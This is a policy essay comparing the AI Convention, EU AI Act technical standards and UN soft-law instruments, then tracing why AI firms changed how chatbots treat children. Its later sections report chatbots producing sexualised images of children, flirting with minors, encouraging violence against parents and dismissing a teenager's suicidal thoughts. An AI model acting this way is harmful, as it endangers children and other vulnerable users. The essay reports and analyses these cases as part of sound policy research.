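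A defender could reply that a treaty without the choice would have lost the country with the most leading AI companies. The drafters also expected governments that chose the looser option to develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolved. Those approaches may become stricter, but Article 3 also lets a party loosen its commitments by amending its declaration at any time. Norway, for example, could switch to Ukraine's formula without leaving the treaty.

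The treaty otherwise allows only one reservation, which lets federal states such as the United States and Canada limit their duties where their states or provinces make the law. On paper that is far stricter than the Convention, which did not prevent Iran's sweeping reservation, but a government that wants to promise little about companies doesn't need a reservation.

The AI Convention also has three exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The Convention on the Rights of the Child allows security limits on certain rights, such as free expression, but it has no general exemption of this kind, and its Article 38 deals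 directly with armies and child soldiers. The AI Convention does not cover a military drone that picks its own targets, and it probably does not cover a dangerous model that a company is still testing in its laboratory.

### Governments reviewing governments

The AI Convention copies the Convention's first deadline, which requires each party to report within two years of joining. After that, parties must report "periodically", whereas the Convention requires a report every five years. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined. The AI Convention has no equivalent of the Committee's eighteen independent experts.

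| Feature | The Convention | The AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives state reports | Independent experts | Governments that have joined |
| Complaints to an international body | Yes, against the 54 states that accept the procedure | None |
| Independent national oversight body | Not in the text | Required |
| General exemption for security or defence | None | Both |
| Notice a state must give to leave | One year | Three to four months |
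| Amending the text | Two-thirds of parties must accept | All parties must accept |

The Conference has no required meeting schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the organisation's ministers ask. Like the Committee's general comments, its recommendations on how to interpret the treaty will not be binding, but they may be harder to dismiss. Iran's objection that general comments do not speak for states would not apply to a text the parties had adopted themselves. However, governments are unlikely to adopt an interpretation that embarrasses several of them.

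The UN already has a similar process, the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments have questioned one another about human rights since 2008. Every member state took part in the first round, a turnout the Committee has never had, although the United States stayed away from its own review in November 2025. Critics complain that governments use much of their speaking time to praise their friends. If the Conference works the same way, it may get its reports on time but learn little from them.

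The lack of experts matters because reporting seems to work partly through shadow reports, press coverage and parliamentary debate, according to Creamer and Simmons. Under the Convention, the Committee can take advice from outside bodies, and governments must make their reports widely available at home. Under the AI Convention, the Conference may hold public hearings "where appropriate", but no one has to publish a report. The Conference will settle the format and process for reporting in its own rules, which it must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners who want a formal place for shadow reports will have to secure it then.

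Funding may be less of a problem for the Conference than for the Committee. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers its members' share of the Conference's costs, and non-member parties pay separately.

The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled, as it expelled Russia, for serious violations of its founding principles. This is the closest the treaty comes to a sanction, but breaking the AI Convention does not trigger it. Disputes between parties go to negotiation, with no court to decide them.

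The AI Convention clearly improves on the older design in national oversight. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Many states set up children's ombudspersons after joining the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but its text did not require them to. A national regulator can visit a company and demand its records, which a committee in Geneva cannot do. The requirement is looser than it sounds, because the drafters allowed governments to use existing bodies, including oversight units inside the departments that supervise AI.

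### What the UN offers instead

At the UN, governments have chosen non-binding instruments. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the oldest, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in November 2021. It goes further than the AI Convention in one respect. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, while the Convention leaves each party to decide on bans.

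UNESCO follows up with readiness assessments, which governments volunteer for. Local experts complete a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, data, skills and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have taken part. The assessments measure how prepared a government is, not how AI systems affect people. The United States was outside UNESCO when the organisation adopted the recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

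The newer instruments are a scientific panel and a forum for governments. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not for any government or company. In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report covering seven areas, one of which includes child safety. According to a summary by IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

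Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss international cooperation and share good practice. It cannot make rules. By November, new co-chairs were planning the second Dialogue. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation at New York University urged them to organise it around the panel's work.

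Supporters believe that such bodies build the agreement that binding rules need. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have in the outcome. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes the case for the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Oweke says scientific panels helped to spur collective action on climate change and biodiversity, but warns that such bodies wither if they lose the balance between scientific independence and political support. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the general argument in 2000 that soft law is easier to agree on, lets governments learn, and can lead to firmer commitments later.

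The Convention's own history partly supports them. The UN adopted a non-binding Declaration of the Rights of the Child in 1959, and the treaty followed thirty years later. For the definition of an AI system, the move from non-binding text to treaty took about six months. The AI Convention uses the revised wording that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put in its non-binding recommendation in November 2023.

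Others think soft instruments take the place of firmer rules. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2018 that talk of ethics can become a way to escape regulation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had helped to write the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, accused the industry of cultivating ethical debates to delay effective laws. They were writing about companies and the EU, but the same worry applies to a government that points to its UNESCO assessment when campaigners ask for a law. The legal scholar Gregory Shaffer and the political scientist Mark Pollack had already argued in 2010 that when powerful states disagree, they may use soft law to undermine binding rules they dislike.

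The two sides disagree mainly about what governments would have done without soft instruments. Globally, these instruments have probably displaced very little, because no binding treaty was on offer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a split between the two leading AI powers that would make such a treaty even harder to reach.

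Displacement is more plausible within a single country, where a parliament could pass a law but a minister would prefer a pledge. Researchers could test for it by comparing how quickly countries passed AI laws after a UNESCO assessment with how quickly similar countries did so without one. The selection effect would complicate this comparison too, because a government that volunteers for an assessment may already be planning a law.

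## Can technical standards bind AI where a rights treaty cannot?

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can order a company to withdraw an AI system and fine it for breaking the rules, which no UN body can do under the Convention. The Act relies on technical standards, written by experts in private organisations, for the details of what companies must do. These standards work a little like the rulebooks of aviation and banking, but so far they bind almost nobody. By early December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had approved only one, and the duty it covers does not apply until December 2027.

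### From a legal duty to a fine

A company that sells schools software to recommend which pupils should join a remedial class will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because the Act puts systems that assess what level of education a person should receive in that category. Article 9, on risk management, requires the company to identify the foreseeable risks to pupils' health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the copy of the article published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, the company must also test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and consider whether the software is likely to harm people under eighteen.

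Article 9 does not say what the thresholds should be. Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to broad "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the Commission sent a formal request to two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas the request covers, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint technical committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings to explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft.

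A standard that the Commission has requested in this way is called a harmonised standard. It has no legal effect until the Commission has checked it against the law and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity.

Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but then they must show in some other way that they comply. If the school software company follows the standard, an authority that suspects a breach has to prove it. That gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, and cautious customers will probably ask them to as well. Makers of facial recognition systems have another reason, because they may assess their own products only if they have applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they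 have to pay an outside assessor.

The school software company may assess itself in any case. It compiles a technical file, declares the software compliant and adds the CE mark, also found on toys and kettles. National authorities can later demand the file, test the software and order the company to fix or withdraw it. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Parents can complain to the authority without first going to court. But no outsider has to examine the software before pupils use it, whereas an airline must satisfy a regulator before it can fly.

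### One approved standard

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together.

The EU responded by postponing the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

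| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in fields such as education, employment and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
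| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The school software company thus gained sixteen months.

The one approved standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It sets out how companies should govern, document and control a system throughout its life. ANEC, a European consumer body that helped to write the standard, argues in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that processes outsiders can verify will better protect consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

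A well-documented process can still produce a dangerous product. TÜV Rheinland, a German assessor, approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which sold breast implants with the CE mark. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone and hiding this from the assessor. Standards for the AI product itself, such as those on accuracy and bias, could catch more, but those are still missing.

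The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rest of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role. The Commission can now fine companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots. Four months is too short to judge the effect. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took almost two years from opening a case against the social network X to fining it in December 2025.

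There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points companies instead to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

The ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect less than five months after adoption, whereas the first standard took more than three years from request to approval. Since 2 December, companies may not sell systems intended for this purpose in the EU. They also may not sell systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material unless they have taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The regulation lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output, but does not specify how effective they must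 be. The ban is the AI Act's most direct protection for children, and legislators enacted it without waiting for a standard. Like a ban on smacking, it prohibits a specific harmful act, which makes it quicker to write.

### What the international standards add

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) write international AI standards through a joint committee. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards agency. The standards cover terminology, data quality and bias, among other topics. One still in development deals with "AI-enhanced nudging", which could matter for chatbots that encourage children to keep talking.

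The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what it finds. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that certify such companies. No general law requires companies to follow either standard. Companies seek certification mostly to reassure business customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, announced its certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so two certified companies could sell chatbots that respond very differently to a distressed child.

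The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's quality management requirement. It found "foundational differences" in what the two mean by risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lawsuit or a lost customer counts. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A system that slightly disadvantages thousands of pupils who never complain is a small risk to the company in ISO's sense but could be a large one under the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC.

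World trade law gives international standards some indirect force. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' aims. Peru used this rule in 2002 to win a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species. A country whose AI exporters follow ISO standards could try the same argument against the EU's own AI standards. The EU would reply that ISO's definition of risk does not protect people's rights. The rule limits how far governments can go beyond international standards, but it does not require companies to meet them.

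### Can a test measure fairness to children?

Critics say no standard can turn a right into a test. Suppose a school uses the remedial-class software on 100 local pupils and 100 recent immigrants. Twenty local pupils need the class, compared with 40 immigrants, because many of the immigrants are still learning the language. In each group, the software finds three-quarters of the pupils who need the class, or 15 locals and 30 immigrants. It also wrongly recommends five locals and ten immigrants, so three out of four recommendations are right in each group.

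The software is fair by those two measures. But it misplaced 5 of the 80 local pupils who did not need the class (about 6%) and 10 of the 60 immigrant pupils who did not need it (about 17%).

Better engineering could reduce the gap, but only perfect predictions would be sure to close it. The share of pupils who are wrongly placed is the product of three numbers:

- the number of pupils who need the class divided by the number who do not (20/80 for locals and 40/60 for immigrants)
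- the share of those needing it that the software finds (3/4 in both groups)
- wrong recommendations divided by right ones (1/3 in both groups)

Multiplying these gives 6% for locals and 17% for immigrants. The last two numbers are the same for both groups, so the difference in need must produce a difference in mistakes. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that, in general, if two groups differ in need, an imperfect predictor cannot be equally good for both on all three measures of fairness.

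A standard can require the company to calculate all three measures for each group, using enough pupils and a method an inspector can repeat. It could also set a maximum gap between groups. But which measure matters most depends on the school. Missing a child who needs help is the worse mistake if the class offers an extra hour a day, but wrongly placing a child is worse if the class separates pupils from their classmates for years. The standard also doesn't address whether a school should sort pupils this way at all.

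An average over 200 pupils also can't show what is best for an individual child. A girl whose marks have fallen since her father died might need to stay with her friends, whatever the software recommends. In a 2013 general comment, the Committee on the Rights of the Child said that officials should work out a child's best interests case by case.

The drafts leave many of the hard choices to companies. The draft on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards institute DIN. The draft on bias includes bias that is unwanted under the company's and its customer's own specification of the system, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*. One company could therefore accept a 17% error rate for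 immigrant pupils while a competitor accepts no more than 6%, and both might meet the standard. The AI Convention leaves governments similar freedom.

This could cause trouble when the Commission reviews the drafts, because its checklist asks for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices and have repeatable tests. An inspector could repeat a company's test and confirm that the company met its own threshold, but that would not show that the threshold was right.

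Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made a legal version of the objection in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). European courts decide discrimination cases in context, asking whom to compare, how large a gap is serious, and whether there is a good reason for it. Wachter and her co-authors proposed a common statistic that companies could report as evidence for judges to interpret. In a later article with Johann Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that standards should require testing and disclosure by default and leave the ethical choices to people closer to the decision.

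Defenders of standards can answer that a specification does not have to cover the whole right. The presumption of conformity is rebuttable and applies only to the AI Act, so a family could still sue the school for discrimination. Without a standard, the school might never learn that the software misplaces immigrants almost three times as often.

Part of the best-interests principle also suits a standard. In its 2013 comment, the Committee treats the principle partly as a rule of procedure that requires decision-makers to assess the effects on the child and explain how they weighed them. Scotland's Court of Session enforced that part when it found that a panel had not considered a boy's interests before limiting contact with his sister. A standard on human oversight could require that a teacher sees the reasons for each recommendation, can overrule it and records why. The critics' objection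 holds for what counts as a fair decision in each case, but much less for the measurements and steps that lead to it.

### Who writes the tests?

If standards contain choices about rights, it matters who makes them. In a 2023 report to governments, *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies*, the UN human rights office warned that standards can strongly affect people's rights, but that the people who write them often lack expertise in human rights. Secrecy, the cost of taking part and industry dominance keep many others out. The report urged standards bodies to open up and to assess how their work affects human rights.

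Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the same concern in 2021, while the AI Act was still a proposal. They argued that the real rules would be made in private standards bodies, where elected politicians have little control and people affected by AI have little say. The German children's charity DKHW points out in *AI Act, its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments* that many AI systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or for monitoring public places, affect children who never use them. Companies that send engineers to standards meetings are unlikely to represent those children.

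In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings made public. The Commission replied that the only affiliation it had on record for each expert was the national standards body that appointed them. It said the work needs industry expertise, and that a central role for companies is reasonable because they are the main users of the standards.

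The Commission also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the charge of domination, but the answers came from the experts themselves, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also does not show who writes the drafts or has time to attend every meeting. The EU gives ANEC about €1.4 million a year for all its standards work, which would not pay for many AI experts.

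Children's campaigners can help to draft the AI standards. 5Rights Foundation, which helped to create General Comment No. 25, takes part in the drafting, and ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the case, because the Commission meaningfully reviews the finished standards (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways to get more of it from the standards bodies. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that are part of EU law, but the Commission says this right does not extend to drafts or minutes.

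The standards are subject to some checks that the Committee's general comments are not. The Commission can refuse a standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one after it is approved. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. In February it had no plans to do so but said it might reconsider. The Committee, however, consults more openly on its drafts. CEN and CENELEC also hold a public enquiry, but someone with no money or technical training would find it hard to use.

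### Where the EU market ends

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere if they sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act can also apply when only a system's output is used there. A company in India that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris will have to follow the high-risk rules, but the Act does not apply if the employer is in Nairobi. The Convention binds Kenya but has no standard for the software.

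European rules may still spread, because companies often find it cheaper to make one product for every market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. It is strongest for products that are costly to make in several versions, but software is often easy to vary by country. Apple launched its AI features on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 but kept them off iPhones in the EU until the following spring, citing EU competition rules. Rules about procedures probably spread more easily than limits on what a product does. A company is unlikely to keep one system of documentation for Germany and a worse one for Kenya, but it can easily switch off a safety feature outside the EU.

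The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. It also exempts systems and models that companies develop solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product goes on sale. The AI Convention has much the same gaps.

The AI Act partly covers internal use. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a Frankfurt bank that builds its own recruitment software will have to meet the high-risk rules even if it never sells the software. The rules for general-purpose models are looser. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer in California could use a powerful unreleased model for its own research for months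 without these standards or fines applying.

Even a companion chatbot sold to families in the EU will normally fall outside the high-risk standards, because it is not on the list of high-risk uses. It must tell users that they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious, and an inspector can easily check for the notice. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit a child's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Regulators and courts will have to decide, without a test to guide them, whether that covers a chatbot that keeps a lonely thirteen-year-old talking until two in the morning.

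## What has made AI companies change how their systems treat children?

Chatbots are a hard test for the Convention because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, which has not ratified it and so has no duties under it. Yet in 2025 and 2026 these companies introduced parental controls, began to estimate users' ages and wrote separate rules for teenagers. One stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters. The dates of these changes and the reasons the companies gave are the best clues to why they made them.

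### Lawsuits, a news report and a questionnaire

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The two companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026.

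Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, on 26 August. OpenAI denies causing his death. On the day they sued, it published a post that mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" and promised parental controls, which it launched about a month later.

In mid-September OpenAI announced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. According to *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025), a summary of the announcement, teenagers and anyone whose age was unclear would get a stricter version of ChatGPT, and adults could prove their age to remove the restrictions. Age estimation protects teenagers and lets OpenAI loosen the rules for adults. A month later the company said it would allow erotica for verified adults.

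Meta changed its chatbot rules after critical press coverage. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

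Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators. One of those regulators, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had ordered seven companies on 11 September to explain how they measured and limited their chatbots' harm to children. The seven included Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The order did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and in form it resembled the written questions the Committee sends to governments. But a company that ignores such an order risks daily fines, and the FTC can sue over what it learns.

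| Date | Change | Reason the company gave | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta retrains its chatbots for teenagers | It was learning how young people use them | Reuters' report |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | "Heartbreaking cases" of users in crisis | The Raine lawsuit |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | News reports and regulators' questions | The FTC's order |
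| December 2025 | OpenAI publishes rules for users aged 13 to 17 | Developmental science and expert advice | More lawsuits and a Californian law |
| January 2026 | X limits Grok's editing of photos of real people | Local laws, for part of the change | Two countries block Grok and Britain investigates |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Helping teenagers learn safely | Florida's lawsuit |

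Only Character.AI named regulators as a reason for its changes. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which announced the December rules, credits developmental science and advice from the American Psychological Association. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* links the same rules to the lawsuits. A company has good reason not to say that a lawsuit made it fix its product, so silence about lawsuits proves little. The timing of the changes is better evidence but not conclusive, since OpenAI may have been working on parental controls before the Raines sued.

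### From opposing a law to asking for one

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. Among other things, it requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue for breaches. A letter on the California State Senate (2025) website, dated the day after the Raines sued, bases its case for the bill on Adam's death. His death may have helped the bill pass but cannot have prompted it, because Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January, before Adam died.

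Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, blamed the veto on industry lobbying and accused OpenAI of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety in her statement *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups had opposed such a bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

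Campaigners then threatened to bypass the legislature. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents about technology, proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI backed a rival one. They merged the two in January 2026. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure would require companies to check users' ages, ban advertising aimed at children, and stop chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

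By August OpenAI was asking Newsom to sign a new bill, SB 1119, which the legislature had named after Adam Raine. The bill's requirements include age checks, risk assessment before launch, independent audits and tools for parents (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). Newsom signed it on 10 September. The law also sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

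OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens two weeks before endorsing the bill, so it already had many of the required features. This makes its change of position less surprising. In the terms Downs and his co-authors used for treaties, SB 1119 was shallower for OpenAI than for a rival that had built none of those features, meaning that it required less change. Legislators had also weakened the bill with a late amendment that narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman tried to lobby Gavin Newsom*, though it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendment.

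Supporting the bill did not stop the lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also counts five private suits that week, including a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought some of the others, says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon followed in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

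The eight states suing OpenAI rely mainly on consumer protection law, which punishes companies for misleading customers and does not depend on children having special rights. The same approach had won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading" protections for young users and that policy should cover the whole industry, not one company.

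### Grok and the limits of fines

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure by scaling up from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. Even if the true number is half that, safeguards had failed on a kind of content that almost every country bans.

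Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within two weeks. Indonesia's communications minister called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then restricted the editing of photographs of real people. It blocked users from creating some images only where those images are illegal, so people's protection depended on national law.

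The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess its platform's risks every year and allowed fines if it did not. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. X chose what to include in its reports, as governments do when they report to the Committee, and the possibility of a fine did not make it candid. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 but had not announced a result by early December.

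Progress elsewhere was slow too. In June Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban on "nudification" tools as much as it needed to enforce its existing rules, and argues that X removed safeguards or never built them in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. Market pressure can therefore also lead companies to leave children less protected.

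### Looking for the Convention

UNICEF published draft advice for AI developers, based on the Convention, in September 2020 and revised it in 2021 after governments and businesses had tried it out. The *Guidance on AI and children*, now in its third version, sets out ten requirements, such as protecting children's data and supporting their best interests. The 2025 edition added material on AI companions and drew on a study of children and carers in twelve countries.

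The first draft of the advice based on the Convention had been public for almost five years when the Raines sued OpenAI, so AI companies had plenty of time to act on it if advice alone were enough to move them. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day of the lawsuit.

OpenAI's main documents on young users, the December 2025 announcement and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), also do not mention the Convention or UNICEF. The closest reference is in OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026). It says the company signed a declaration on children's rights and dignity at the Vatican, and it recommends telling parents about changed settings in a way "consistent with the child's age and rights". The blueprint is a proposal to European lawmakers, which may explain why it mentions rights and the rules for the chatbot do not.

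Meta is a more troubling case because its 2021 human rights policy lists the Convention among the instruments the company uses. Four years later, its staff had guidelines that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. The policy evidently did not reach the people who wrote the chatbots' instructions. Companies can also use rights texts more directly, in training a model. In 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles for training its chatbot, Claude, and took some of them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but none from the Convention.

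Governments bound by the Convention have not consistently done more than California. Canada ratified the Convention in 1991, but SickKids, a Toronto children's hospital, complained in *AI chatbots and companions* that the country relied entirely on voluntary measures and non-binding standards. In September 2025, however, Australia's online safety regulator, which must take the Convention into account, registered industry codes that cover chatbots. Brazil's ban on profiling children has the clearest link to the treaty, but it was not written with chatbots in mind. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), which compares six jurisdictions, found that few had adopted rules specific to chatbots.

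Campaigners who do cite the Convention mostly address governments. 5Rights Foundation (2026) published a joint statement in July that relies on the treaty and on General Comment No. 25. A year earlier, seven weeks before the Raines sued, Firmino and Vosloo (2025) at UNICEF had warned about companion chatbots in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*. They described bots that had encouraged violence against parents or dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts. The warning was correct, but no company named it as a reason for changing anything.

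### Do the written rules change the answers?

A company can publish good rules for teenagers and still sell a chatbot that doesn't follow them. For a study in *JAMA Network Open* (October 2025), Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in 83% of the conversations, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. The assistants suggested professional help 73% of the time, and the companions 11%.

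Brewster's conversations were short, and OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long ones. Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tried longer exchanges on Character.AI, using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups themselves decided what counted as harmful, so the number is less reliable than Brewster's, but it describes the product before the company closed open-ended chat to minors, which was a stronger remedy than any rule about what the characters should say.

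The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent ChatGPT's underlying model 60 risky prompts, 20 times each, and reported in August 2025 that 53% of the 1,200 answers contained harmful content. In October it tested GPT-5 and its predecessor on 120 prompts. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of them and its predecessor to 43%. With so few prompts, chance alone could produce a gap that size, so the test is poor evidence that GPT-5 was worse, though it is better evidence that GPT-5 was not much safer. The test also bypassed the ChatGPT app, where some of the protections for teenagers operate.

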